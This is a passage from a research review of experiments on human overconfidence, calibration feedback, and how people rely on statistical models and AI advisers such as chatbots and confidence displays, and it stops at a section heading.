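### Calibration graphs and prompts

Students working for course credit might not have cared how well they did, so the researchers paid 148 students and university employees $10 each for the second experiment. Because the payment didn't depend on accuracy, it only partly addresses the concern. A stronger argument is that participants who didn't care could have copied the equation every time, which takes less effort than studying the jurors. Arkes, Dawes and Christensen had also found in 1986 that more motivated people used a decision rule less.

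Everyone in this experiment could use the equation and received outcome feedback during practice. The researchers varied two things separately. One was whether participants saw calibration feedback before the test, in the form of bar graphs comparing their average confidence with their percentage of correct answers. One graph covered all the practice trials, another only the trials where they had agreed with the equation, and a third only those where they had disagreed. For each graph, they had to say whether it showed overconfidence, underconfidence or good calibration.

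After every 40 practice trials, some participants also said whether they had been right at least half the time when their predictions differed from the equation's. The aim was to draw their attention to the cases where they were most likely to be wrong.

The calibration graphs had a promising precedent. In 1980 Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave people between 3 and 11 sets of 200 questions, with extensive feedback on their calibration after each set. People were better calibrated after the first session, and further sessions added little. The test results in the juror task were less encouraging:

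| Before the test, participants had | Looked at the equation | Agreed with it | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither graphs nor prompts | 29% | 81% | 7 points |
| Graphs only | 26% | 81% | 6 points |
| Prompts only | 39% | 83% | 8 points |
| Graphs and prompts | 48% | 86% | 6 points |

The graphs had no detectable effect on any of the measures. After the test, people who had seen them still believed they had been right in about 45% of their disagreements with the equation, even though they had looked at a graph of exactly this kind of case shortly before. The true figure was again about a quarter. Sieck and Arkes suggest that some people dismissed the practice jurors as an unusually tricky set, and that others ignored the graphs.

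The prompts led participants to look at the equation more often. Averaged across the groups, those who had answered the prompts looked at it on about 44% of test trials, compared with 28% for the others. Their agreement with the equation rose by only a few points, an increase of borderline statistical significance.

But the prompts didn't measurably reduce overconfidence, either in the test or towards the end of practice, even though people used the equation more. This counts against overconfidence as the only reason people neglect it. People who received the prompts often chose to check the equation during practice, and they may just have got used to it. Or those who tracked their disagreements may have noticed how often the equation was right, and so learned more about it than about themselves. The prompts also brought the correlation between attitudes and use close to zero, whereas people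 who disliked statistics otherwise looked at the equation less.

### Feedback that people had to remember

In the third experiment, Sieck and Arkes made the calibration feedback harder to ignore. After each graph disappeared, participants had to enter their average confidence and their percentage of correct answers from memory. They also had to say in which direction and by how much they should adjust their confidence to be well calibrated. They could go back to the graph, but the program didn't let them continue until every answer was right.

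The researchers first checked the effect of this feedback on people who never saw the equation. Average confidence was 71.1% with the feedback and 74.6% without it, while accuracy hardly differed. The difference in confidence was small and reached statistical significance only in a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect only in the predicted direction. People who had received the feedback were still overconfident by about 13 points.

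In the main experiment, 75 students judged 60 practice jurors without the equation or any outcome feedback. About half of them then received the stronger calibration feedback, and everyone judged 60 more jurors with the equation available. The last two rows of the table concern only the trials on which the student disagreed with the equation, and the last row is the estimate minus the reported overconfidence:

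| | No calibration feedback | Stronger calibration feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Looked at the equation | 48% | 68% |
| Agreed with it | 78% | 87% |
| Correct answers | 64% | 68% |
| Average confidence | 74% | 74% |
| Overconfidence | 10 points | 6 points |
| Estimated accuracy when disagreeing | 61% | 54% |
| Actual accuracy when disagreeing | about 25% | about 20% |

Students who received the feedback looked at the equation more, agreed with it more and were more accurate. This is the most direct evidence that overconfidence causes people to neglect a model, because the researchers assigned the feedback at random and it covered only the students' own performance.

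The feedback only partly reduced the accuracy students lost by disagreeing with the equation, even though they had no private information that could justify an override. Without feedback, students disagreed with the equation on 22% of trials and were right on about a quarter of those, so their accuracy was about 0.22 × (75 − 25) = 11 percentage points lower than if they had always followed it. With feedback, they disagreed on about 13% of trials and were right on about 20% of those, a loss of about 0.13 × (80 − 20) = 8 points.

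The table also shows that overconfidence fell because accuracy rose, while average confidence did not change. The unchanged average fits the researchers' explanation, because the button displayed the equation's confidence, which averaged 75%. Students who used the equation more may have lowered their confidence in their own guesses and then replaced it with the equation's figure. But the researchers did not observe that drop in the students whose reliance rose. The evidence for it comes from the separate group that never saw the equation.

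The third experiment, which tested the stronger feedback, differed from the second, which used graphs, in more than the memory questions. Students in the third experiment hadn't seen the equation during practice, so they had never watched it make a mistake. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people choose a model less often after seeing it perform, which may help explain why even students without calibration feedback looked at the equation on 48% of trials in the third experiment, compared with 29% in the second. The stronger feedback might have had less effect on people who had already seen the equation make mistakes, as most professionals have with the models they use.

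Some psychologists have argued that overconfidence is only a statistical artefact of random error in people's judgements. Sieck and Arkes reply that an artefact wouldn't have practical consequences, whereas in their third experiment, correcting people's overconfidence changed their behaviour. This result is good evidence that feedback on calibration matters, although it doesn't show how much of the measured overconfidence is real.

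### How little the belief changed

The test followed immediately after the feedback, so the third experiment can't show whether people would still use the equation more a week later.

The students' beliefs are a second reason for caution. Those who had received the stronger feedback still thought they had been right in 54% of their disagreements with the equation, not significantly less than the other group's 61%. The true figure was about 20%. Their behaviour had changed much more. They overrode the equation on about 8 of the 60 test jurors, compared with 13 for the other group.

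People can accept that they are less accurate than they thought and still trust their own judgement whenever it conflicts with a model. One participant in the juror experiments used the equation mainly to check their own answers and wrote: "If they did differ, however, I still went with my gut feeling." Someone who does this will often consult the model and agree with it, but will ignore it whenever it could correct them.

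The feedback in the third experiment couldn't address this directly. Because students practised without the equation, their graphs showed how often they were right overall, but not how often they were right when they disagreed with it. The graphs in the second experiment did show this, but participants weren't asked the memory questions. None of these experiments gave people a record of their own disagreements with the model and required them to recall and act on it.

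Sieck and Arkes concluded that raising people's confidence in the model may be more practical than trying to reduce their overconfidence, which is very hard to do.

### Calibrating confidence before AI advice

Ma and colleagues studied the same question with an AI system and online participants from Prolific. Participants used eight facts about a person, such as age, education and occupation, to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. The AI system was right on 15 of the 20 cases in the main task.

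Their first study, of 94 people, measured calibration without trying to change it. People with larger calibration errors had higher rates of both underreliance (a correlation of 0.40) and overreliance (0.34). The study used the older kind of reliance measure, which leaves out people's first answers, and this may explain part of the correlations. Suppose Eva ignores the AI system completely, is 90% sure of every answer and is right on 60%. Her calibration error is large, and each of her mistakes counts as underreliance if the AI system was right and as overreliance if it was wrong. If she were better at the task, her calibration error and both reliance rates would fall, even if she still ignored the AI system.

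The second study compared three ways to calibrate confidence, using 241 people who worked without AI advice:

| Method | What people did |
|---|---|
| Thinking the opposite | Before stating their confidence, they named facts that favoured the other answer and the likeliest reason they could be wrong |
| Betting | They bet up to 10 coins on each prediction, with 200 coins worth $1 |
| Calibration status feedback | They judged 20 extra cases, saw after each one the true answer and whether they had been overconfident or underconfident, and then saw a summary |
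| Control | They only made predictions and stated their confidence |

Thinking the opposite and calibration status feedback both reduced calibration error compared with the control group. Betting didn't, perhaps because people could lose at most five cents on a prediction. People found thinking the opposite more mentally demanding than the other methods. It would also take time on every case, while the feedback needs only one session. That session requires past cases with known outcomes, however.

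People in the control group were the worst calibrated, but they rated their confidence as more appropriate than people who had considered the opposite or received feedback rated theirs. An agency therefore can't find out which staff need calibration feedback by asking them.

All three methods also made people more accurate. The feedback group probably improved through practice, since its members had judged 20 extra cases and learned the answers. These gains in accuracy complicate any claim about calibration, because someone who becomes more accurate without becoming more confident is automatically less overconfident.

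### Better calibration without better reliance

In their third study, Ma and colleagues added AI advice. Of the 117 participants, 57 received calibration status feedback and 60 did not. Everyone then made a first prediction, saw the AI system's answer and confidence, and made a final prediction.

The feedback worked as intended on confidence, and people who had received it had a smaller calibration error. They also made fewer wrong final decisions when the AI system was right, which the researchers count as lower underreliance, and their final accuracy was higher. But there were no significant differences on several other measures:

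- how often people's final answers agreed with the AI system
- how often they switched to its answer after disagreeing
- how often they were wrong when it was wrong
- how often they were right in the end when they had disagreed with it at first

The last of these tests appropriate reliance best, because it leaves out cases where the person and the AI system agreed from the start. Since it didn't improve, the lower underreliance probably came largely from better first answers. People who had received the feedback were right on 78% of cases before they saw any advice, compared with 75% for the AI system.

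The feedback did change how people settled disagreements. People who received it were more likely to choose whichever answer had the higher stated confidence, their own or the AI system's. This rule is sensible if both are well calibrated, but it still fails in many individual cases. The AI system was right on 9 of its 10 high-confidence cases and 6 of its 10 low-confidence cases. Its confidence was therefore misleading on 7 of the 20 cases, the one high-confidence case it got wrong and the six low-confidence cases it got right, even though its confidence matched its accuracy almost perfectly on average.

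In these cases, people who had received calibration feedback made significantly more errors than those who hadn't, but in the other 13 they made significantly fewer. Well-calibrated people know how often an answer given with a certain confidence will be right, but not which of those answers are wrong. To identify the wrong ones, they would need private information or knowledge of the kinds of case in which the AI system fails.

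The result is consistent with the juror experiments. Students in those experiments were much less accurate than the equation, so almost any increase in reliance on it improved their answers. In the income task, people who had received calibration feedback were already slightly more accurate than the AI system, so following it more often would not have helped them unless they could choose the right cases. Calibration feedback is therefore most likely to raise accuracy where a model is clearly better than the people using it.

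Ma and colleagues contrast their method with an experiment by He and others, who used a tutorial to correct inflated self-assessment. The tutorial addressed how well people thought they did on the task overall, but deciding whether to accept advice requires a judgement about each case. Ma and colleagues report that both studies found a complicated relationship between self-assessment and reliance.

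### Confidence copied from the AI system

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Beyond Awareness*, used the same income task and nearly the same feedback, but got a more discouraging result. In their first study, 128 people judged 20 cases with feedback after each one. Of these people, 90.6% were overconfident, with average confidence more than five points above their accuracy, and only one person was underconfident by more than five points.

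In the second study, 159 people judged 20 cases with feedback and then saw a summary of their calibration, including a label such as "over-confident". They then judged 20 new cases. The researchers assigned a third of them to work alone, a third to answer before seeing the AI system's advice, and a third to receive advice in a form that depended on their calibration. Most of this last group saw the advice immediately when the AI system was confident, and only after giving their own first answer when it wasn't.

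| Help with the second 20 cases | Accuracy, first 20 then second 20 | Calibration error, first 20 then second 20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.3%, then 60.4% | 0.19, then 0.19 |
| Advice after a first answer | 62.9%, then 70.3% | 0.19, then 0.09 |
| Personalised advice | 60.7%, then 67.1% | 0.22, then 0.13 |

The paper's text gives somewhat higher overall calibration errors than this table, so their exact sizes are uncertain. But people who worked alone were clearly no better calibrated just after reading a summary of their own overconfidence. By the researchers' criterion, 42 of the 53 were overconfident before this feedback and 44 were after it.

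This seems to conflict with the improvement that Ma and colleagues found among people working without AI advice. However, they compared people who had received feedback with people who hadn't, while Cau and Spano compared the same people on two sets of cases. A harder second set could have hidden an improvement. If people learned most from the first few rounds of feedback, the figures for the first set would already include much of their progress. The two studies don't settle whether this kind of feedback improves calibration, but Cau and Spano's shows that most people can remain overconfident after receiving it. Cau and Spano also cite a 2025 experiment by Martin and Mandel in which neither outcome feedback nor scores for people's probability judgements reduced overconfidence.

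The groups with AI advice became better calibrated, but apparently by copying the AI system's confidence as well as its answers. Cau and Spano found that the 49 overconfident people who answered before seeing the advice gave the same final answer as the AI system 88% of the time. They were wrong in 11% of the cases where the AI system was right and 86% of the cases where it was wrong. The 86% includes cases they would have got wrong without the advice. Their final accuracy was about 70%, below the 75% they would have reached by always accepting the advice.

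Relying on a model can therefore improve people's calibration, whereas the hypothesis was that better calibration would change how they rely on the model. This may also have happened in the third juror experiment, where the button showed the equation's confidence. To find out whether people understand their own accuracy, researchers have to measure their confidence before showing them the advice.

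Every participant in this study received calibration feedback, so it can't show whether the feedback raised or lowered reliance. The overconfident people who answered first switched to the AI system's answer in 59% of disagreements. In the third study by Ma and colleagues, people who had received similar feedback switched in 27%, probably in part because they were much more accurate on their own. Calibration feedback evidently doesn't always lead to the same level of reliance.

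People who scored high on a test of open-minded thinking, the willingness to weigh evidence against their own view, were more accurate and agreed with the AI system more. People who enjoyed effortful thinking rated their own accuracy higher but were no more accurate. Professionals who like hard problems may therefore be especially likely to overrate their own solutions.

### Advice that changes confidence

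People often use generative AI for open-ended work, which, unlike predicting someone's income, has no single right answer. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked people to plan four events, including a camping trip and an office recruitment event. The two experiments show how confidence and reliance are connected when people can accept some of the advice and reject the rest. They don't test whether calibration feedback works, because nobody received any.

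In the first experiment, 200 Americans could ask to see a plan written by GPT-4, and they did so for 81% of the events. Participants whose confidence in their own planning was one standard deviation higher had roughly 80% lower odds of asking, while the same increase in confidence in generative AI was associated with about five times higher odds. Among those who asked, the more self-confident wrote plans that were less similar to the advice. The overconfidence hypothesis predicts both patterns.

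The researchers had secretly removed an important step from each AI-written plan. People who asked for advice covered about twice as many of the steps in a model answer as those who didn't, but they included the missing step only half as often (in 15% of plans, compared with 30%). Their confidence in themselves was not detectably related to whether they included it. People chose whether to ask, so the difference could be due to who wanted help rather than to the advice itself.

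A second experiment avoided this problem by randomly assigning 300 people to receive advice or not. This time the researchers removed three steps from each AI-written plan. People who saw the advice included 18% of the missing steps, compared with 25% for those who planned alone. The advice made plans more complete overall but made people less likely to notice what it left out. In this experiment, more confident people did include more of the missing steps, whether or not they had seen the advice. Lowering everyone's confidence could therefore discourage some of the people who are best at finding gaps in the advice.

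Colombatto and colleagues also conclude that seeing the advice raised people's confidence in themselves. The evidence for this is thin, because average self-confidence after the task did not differ between people who saw the advice and people who didn't. The claim depends on a weaker link between self-confidence before and after the task in the group that saw the advice. The evidence that advice raised confidence in the AI system is better, since that group rated the system's information higher afterwards than the other group did.

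A correlation between confidence and reliance can therefore arise whichever one causes the other. An analyst may come to trust a decision aid more because she has used it for years, and a survey would find the same pattern as if her trust had come first. Apart from the third juror experiment, very little of this evidence comes from changing people's confidence and then measuring whether they followed a model.

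## Experiments with feedback on the model's accuracy and confidence

Overconfidence in one's own judgement is hard to reduce, so researchers have also tried teaching people about the model. Suppose a doctor uses a model that reads X-rays. She might learn how accurate it is (it may be right on 85% of scans), whether to trust its confidence (it may be right on only 70% of the scans for which it displays 90% confidence), and where it fails (it may often miss fractures in young children). Knowing its accuracy helps her decide how much to rely on it in general. To rely on it more for one scan than for another, she needs to know something about its confidence or its typical errors.

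### How often the model is right

People can learn a model's accuracy from a published figure or by watching the model work. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, separated the two in large randomised experiments with laypeople, measuring how often people changed their predictions to match the model's and how much they said they trusted it. Both stated and observed accuracy affected trust, and the effect of stated accuracy could depend on observed accuracy. An agency that advertises a model as 90% accurate therefore can't assume the figure will have the same effect once staff have watched the model work.

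*On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) describes an experiment on detecting deception. People trusted the model more when they saw its stated accuracy, even if that was only 50%, which is no better than tossing a coin. The effect almost disappeared when the researchers also explained the percentage as a frequency. Some people may have taken any number as a sign of quality.

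Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, tested a model's stated accuracy, observed accuracy and displayed confidence together. According to Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, stated and observed accuracy substantially affected trust, but the confidence displayed with each prediction had very little effect.

People who know a model's accuracy may still make poor use of its answers. In a study by Cohen and colleagues, participants solving visual puzzles had read that the AI system was right about three-quarters of the time, but they got only 50% right after seeing its answers, compared with 37% alone. They would probably have done much better by copying every answer the AI gave.

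### Five conversations with an assistant

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people learn how reliable a chatbot is by talking to it. In the first three experiments, American psychology students each answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and got about half right. Each student then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, a language model from OpenAI, for up to five minutes per question, and answered those questions again. The researchers instructed the model to argue for a particular answer, whether true or false.

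The assistant established a track record in the first four conversations by arguing for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth conversation it always disagreed with the student, and the researchers recorded whether the student switched to its answer.

The 123 students in the first experiment learned the correct answer after every conversation, while the 128 in the second received no feedback. Both experiments ended with a question the student had been unsure about. The third experiment assigned feedback at random and left out the assistant that was right half the time. It ended with the question that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), so the assistant always argued for a wrong answer. Of its 420 students, 203 had conversations, and the others saw only a one-line recommendation.

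The table shows how many students switched to the assistant's answer in the fifth conversation:

| Assistant's record | Student unsure, feedback | Student unsure, no feedback | Student sure and correct, feedback | Student sure and correct, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% | 67% | 38% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Never right | 61% | 89% | 21% | 48% |

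Without feedback, the assistant's record made no detectable difference, since the gap between 38% and 48% could be due to chance. With feedback, students relied much less on an assistant that had always been wrong. But 61% of the unsure students still switched to its answer after seeing it get four in a row wrong, compared with the roughly 40% that the researchers estimated would have switched by chance.

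Feedback also increased one kind of overreliance. The last two columns show students who started with the correct answer and then received the first wrong answer from an assistant with a perfect record. Among students whose feedback had confirmed that record, 67% gave up their correct answer, compared with 38% of those who had received no feedback. Trusting an assistant that has been right four times out of four is reasonable, but students could not tell from its record that the fifth answer was wrong.

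Students who received no feedback still noticed some of the false claims. When the assistant disagreed with them during the first four conversations of the third experiment, it persuaded them 81% of the time when its answer was true and 48% when it was false. But those who had resisted false claims were no more sceptical of the assistant in the fifth conversation. In the second experiment, students thought the assistant that was never right was wrong more often than the one that was always right (4.0 versus 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but they followed both equally.

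Someone who is usually right about a subject could notice that a bad assistant disagrees with them more than a good one does. People often have this clue outside the laboratory, but the design removed it. Students had been confident about all four of the early questions but right on only two. The assistant that was always right agreed with them on those two, and the assistant that was never right agreed with them on the other two, so both agreed with them half the time. Jones and colleagues cite two earlier studies, with simpler forms of advice, in which people adapted to the quality of an adviser without feedback.

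The contrast between "always right" and "never right" is also much sharper than most real differences between models. A model that is right 90% of the time has a 66% chance (0.9⁴) of getting four cases in a row right, and a model that is right 75% of the time has a 32% chance. Four successes in a row are only about twice as likely from the better model, so a person would need many more cases to tell the two apart. This may partly explain why outcome feedback had a clear effect here but no significant effect on how often students in the juror experiments used an equation that was right about three-quarters of the time.

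Conversation made the assistant more persuasive, but may not have changed how students learned from its record. Only 17% of students switched after seeing just the one-line recommendation, compared with 42% after a conversation. Among those given feedback, 25% followed an assistant that had always been right, and 6% followed one that had always been wrong. Students may have learned only whether the assistant's answer was a good clue, without coming to trust it as they would a person.

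Participants in these experiments earned no money for correct answers, and all five conversations took place in one session. Feedback may also be late or missing in ordinary use, as it often is for people who review automated safety checks.

### Language models compared with human advisers

The fourth experiment compared a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5, with human advisers. Of its 386 online participants, 263 made decisions and the others gave advice. All the decision-makers received feedback. The adviser had been right in either all or half of the first four conversations. Across the five conversations, including those in which the adviser agreed with them from the start, the decision-makers' final answers matched the language model's 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65%.

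This is weaker evidence of algorithm appreciation than it seems, because the two kinds of adviser gave different advice. The language model's messages were about four times as long as the human advisers', and it used mathematics in 59% of conversations, compared with 13% for the humans. The human advisers were ordinary participants who had to defend whichever answer the researchers gave them. Even when that answer was correct, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the model. The adviser was identified only as "an advisor", but 94% of participants who talked to the language model recognised it as an AI system. The experiment shows that a fluent language model can outdo an amateur, but it doesn't show that people would prefer the model to an expert, or to a person who gave the same advice in the same words.

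A good record made participants more likely to follow the language model, but not clearly more likely to follow human advisers. In the last conversation, 90% of participants switched to the model's answer if it had always been right, and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. Human advisers may get little credit for a right answer if their explanation is muddled.

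When the language model disagreed with participants in the first conversation, 83% switched to its answer, compared with 50% for a human adviser. Over the first four conversations of the first experiment, the share of students whom the assistant persuaded when it disagreed with them fell from 77% to 54% if it was right half the time, and from 56% to 35% if it was never right. Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in language models and lose it when they see errors.

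That conclusion is probably right about errors, and it fits Dietvorst and colleagues' finding that people turn away from a model after seeing it make mistakes. But it understates how much a good record can increase reliance on a model. In the third experiment, students who received feedback on an assistant that was always right followed it far more often than those who received none. In the fourth, an exploratory comparison also found that the rate of following a language model with a perfect record rose from 74% in the first conversation to 90% in the last. An experiment has little room to detect an increase when most people already follow the model at the start.

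### Learning what a model's confidence means

Many models display a confidence score with each answer, and the score may be too high or too low. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether people can learn to correct for this. They recruited 200 people online and showed them coloured dots moving for one second. Participants then saw an AI system's answer about which colour had the most dots, with its confidence score. They judged whether the answer was correct and were told straight away whether they were right. There were equal numbers of dots of each colour, so people could succeed only by learning what the confidence scores meant.

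The system was right half the time for everyone, but the researchers varied how its confidence related to its accuracy. Each participant saw one version for 50 trials:

| Confidence scores | Best rule for accepting an answer | People's accuracy, first 10 trials then last 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Accept above 50% | 62%, then 86% |
| Overconfident | Accept above about 75% | 55%, then 87% |
| Underconfident | Accept above about 25% | 62%, then 88% |
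| Reversed | Accept below 50% | 42%, then 69% |

People learned to correct for the system's overconfidence or underconfidence about as well as they learned the standard scores. Those who used the overconfident system accepted 62% of its wrong answers at the start and 19% at the end.

To describe how people learned, the researchers used a model with two quantities. Baseline trust (b) is a person's general readiness to believe the system. Confidence sensitivity (w) is how much a higher score raises that belief. The model uses log odds, the natural logarithm of the odds:

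log odds of perceived accuracy = b + w × (log odds of displayed confidence)

Someone with b = 0 and w = 1 treats the model's displayed confidence as its chance of being right. People started with averages of about b = 0.60 and w = 0.69, so they treated a displayed confidence of 50% as a 65% chance of being right, and one of 90% as an 89% chance.

After each trial, the person compares what happened with what they expected. The error is 1 minus the perceived accuracy if the system was right, and 0 minus the perceived accuracy if it was wrong. Then

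new b = b + (learning rate for b) × error

new w = w + (learning rate for w) × error × (log odds of displayed confidence)

Suppose someone with the average starting values sees the overconfident system give a wrong answer at 90% confidence. This person initially treats a displayed 90% as an 89% chance of being right, so the error is −0.89. The estimated learning rates after a wrong answer from this system were 0.46 for b and 0.05 for w, so b falls from 0.60 to 0.19 and w from 0.69 to 0.59. The person now treats a displayed 90% as an 82% chance of being right. A correct answer would have raised this estimate from 89% to only 92%.

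Learning rates depended on whether the system's answer was right. With the overconfident system, baseline trust changed faster after wrong answers (0.46) than after right ones (0.29), whereas confidence sensitivity changed mainly after right answers (0.55, compared with 0.05 after wrong ones). Both patterns reversed with the underconfident system. Li and Steyvers interpret this as people learning most from the most informative outcomes, such as a confident mistake, which is strong evidence that a system is overconfident. The rates are estimates from a model that matched 75% of people's decisions, so a different account of the learning might also fit the data.

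By the last trial, average baseline trust had fallen to −1.9 for the overconfident system and risen to 2.5 for the underconfident one. A person with a baseline of −1.9 treats a displayed confidence of 50% as a 13% chance that the system is right.

Reversed confidence was much harder to learn. In the last 20 trials, 44% of the people in the reversed-confidence group were right no more than 60% of the time, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. Their confidence sensitivity ended near zero, meaning they had stopped treating high confidence as a sign that the system was right but hadn't learned to treat it as a sign that the system was wrong. The people who learned the reversal ended with a sensitivity of about −2.15. After the system gave a wrong answer, they changed their sensitivity about 30 times as fast as those who didn't learn (a rate of 0.50, compared with 0.015).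 Those who learned the reversal and those who didn't had similar learning rates for baseline trust.

These results are encouraging, but the task was unusually easy to learn from. The confidence scores for right and wrong answers hardly overlapped, so someone who knew the best rule could have told them apart 97% of the time. In the income task that Ma and colleagues used, the AI system was often right even when its confidence was low. These results also come from participants who had no good answer of their own to defend. A professional who learns that a system is underconfident may still reject its advice when it contradicts her own judgement.

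### When confidence is misleading

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, studied people who had their own answers and received no feedback on the system. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. People answered alone, then saw a suggestion labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The researchers had scripted the suggestions, 10 of which were correct. In a pilot study, people working alone got about 26% right.

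The study calls a suggestion calibrated if it was correct with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and miscalibrated if it was wrong with high confidence or correct with low confidence. Seeing the suggestion raised people's accuracy by 20 percentage points on the 8 calibrated puzzles and by 2 points on the 7 miscalibrated ones. (The other 5 had medium confidence.)

The study judges calibration one answer at a time, which is not the usual meaning of the term. A system that is right on 9 of 10 answers given with 90% confidence is well calibrated in the usual sense, but this study would still class the wrong answer as miscalibrated. The result is better described as people following the confidence label, which helped them when the label correctly indicated whether the suggestion was right and helped little otherwise. Everyone saw both kinds of suggestion, on different puzzles in a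 fixed order, so differences in puzzle difficulty could also explain part of the gap. The study can't show how much accuracy an agency would gain by replacing a badly calibrated system with a well-calibrated one.

People who started with a wrong answer usually kept it when they received a correct suggestion with low confidence, but usually switched when the correct suggestion had high confidence. People who started with the right answer mostly kept it even against a wrong suggestion with high confidence, but they gave it up more often than when the wrong suggestion had low confidence. Participants rated high-confidence advice as more useful than low-confidence advice (2.48 versus 1.87 on a four-point scale). Their usefulness ratings for calibrated and miscalibrated advice differed much less (2.21 versus 2.09).

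### Changing the confidence that people see

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, found that showing an AI system as more confident than it was could make people's final predictions more accurate and more confident. They used data from thousands of interactions to predict how people respond to AI advice, then worked out how to alter the displayed confidence scores to improve people's final answers. They tested this with hundreds of people on four tasks.

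The result makes sense if people give good advice too little weight, because exaggerated confidence can correct for that. But exaggeration also makes wrong advice more persuasive, which matters more when the system is less accurate or an error is very harmful. It may also stop working once people get feedback, since participants in the dot experiment learned to discount an overconfident system within 50 trials. An ethical objection is that a doctor who is responsible for a decision has a strong claim to know the system's actual confidence.

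Nizri and colleagues compared honest calibration with a similar adjustment. In one experiment, 150 online workers saw a model's probability of rain and said how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In another, 175 acted as loan officers, rating how likely they were to approve each loan before and after seeing the model's probability of repayment. Everyone judged 20 cases and learned each outcome.

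Some participants saw the original model's probabilities and others saw calibrated ones. Two further groups saw versions of these that the researchers had adjusted using prospect theory, which describes how people make decisions under risk. According to the theory, people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low probabilities as higher. With the values the researchers used, people treat a displayed 90% as about 79%, and a displayed 10% as about 17%. The adjustment reverses this by displaying a 79% probability as 90%.

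Calibration alone made almost no difference to how closely people's decisions followed the model's predictions. In both experiments, decisions correlated significantly more strongly with the predictions of the calibrated model when it included the prospect theory adjustment than when it did not. People's stated trust did not differ significantly between these versions. The only version with lower trust ratings was a fifth one, in which the outcomes were random.

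Calibrating the model may have had so little effect because the original was not badly calibrated. Its expected calibration error was about 9 percentage points for rain and 6 for loans, and calibration reduced both to less than 1. Few people would notice such a change in 20 cases while answering on a five-point scale. A higher correlation doesn't necessarily mean better decisions, and the adjusted probabilities are miscalibrated if people read them as ordinary probabilities. The experiments are therefore better evidence for people responding to more extreme numbers than for calibration being useless.

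### Why a calibrated model is not enough

A model can be perfectly calibrated and still give a person no help in deciding when to override it. Suppose a model displays 80% confidence on 100 child welfare referrals and is right on 80 of them. Half of the families have lived in the county for years, and the agency has long records on them. The other half have just arrived. The call worker disagrees with the model on 10 referrals in each group:

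| | Known families (50) | New families (50) |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 39 | 29 |
| Only the model right | 9 | 3 |
| Only the worker right | 1 | 7 |
| Both wrong | 1 | 11 |

Always following the model gives 80 correct decisions, and always following her own judgement gives 76. If she follows the model for known families and her own judgement for new ones, she gets 48 + 36 = 84. The screen shows the same 80% confidence for every family, so she can't tell from it when to follow the model. She has to know that the model does badly when it has few records.

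The model is right on 48 of the 50 known families and 32 of the 50 new ones, so it could display 96% for known families and 64% for new ones. That display would also be perfectly calibrated, and much more useful, but she would still have to compare the model's accuracy with her own. She is right on 36 of the 50 new families, or 72%, so she should prefer her own judgement there. If she wrongly believes that she is also right on 98% of known families, she will override the model on those too.

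Experiments with real displays suggest that people find this comparison difficult. Corvelo Benz and Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, cite several lines of evidence that people struggle to use confidence values to learn when to trust a prediction. In a second study by Cohen and colleagues, 100 people, split into five groups of 20, solved visual puzzles. The AI system was right on 60% of the puzzles. People who worked without it got 25% right, and the groups that saw its answer, with or without extra information, got between 54% and 61%. The group shown the probability of each possible answer scored highest, but not significantly higher than the group shown the answer alone.

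People who saw the probabilities chose the system's answer on 76% of the puzzles it got right, but found the correct answer on only 38% of those it got wrong. The researchers calculated that accuracy would have been higher, at 69.5%, under a fixed rule that used the same information. The rule would have kept the system's answer whenever its top probability was far enough ahead of the second, and let the person decide the rest. They calculated this afterwards from the same group's answers, so the rule still needs to be tested on new people.

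Written explanations can help people find a model's errors if they can check the reasoning. In a third study, 80 people answered logic questions from the American law school admission test, again with an AI system that was right 60% of the time. Those who saw a language model's explanation of its answer got 72.5% right, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only the answer and 47% for those who saw probabilities. The explanation group was the only one in these two studies to do clearly better than the AI system alone, though it still left more than half of the system's errors uncorrected. On the visual puzzles, people who saw a language model's explanation corrected 16% of the system's errors, the lowest share of any group. People can check a verbal argument step by step, but may find it harder to check a description of a visual pattern.

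## Studies over time of whether reliance lasts

Reliance on a model is durable if it continues after the feedback stops, in a later session, on new cases, and after the model has made an error that people can see. A call worker might follow a risk score while her supervisor sends weekly results, then stop when the results do. Another might follow the score without seeing any results, but abandon it after a child it rated as low risk ends up in hospital.

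The feedback experiments seldom tested more than two of these conditions. Sieck and Arkes's third juror experiment measured how much students relied on the equation for new cases after feedback had stopped, but it did so in the same session, and the students never saw the equation make a mistake. Participants in Li and Steyvers's coloured-dot experiment saw many mistakes, but they got feedback on every trial. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's 1980 study ran over several sessions, but feedback continued throughout and participants had no model to rely on.

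Most evidence covering months or years comes from hospitals and courts that introduced a score. The cases below show how long people keep using a model in ordinary work. None of them tested calibration feedback, so they don't show whether it would have prolonged that use.

### A heart-disease score in an emergency department

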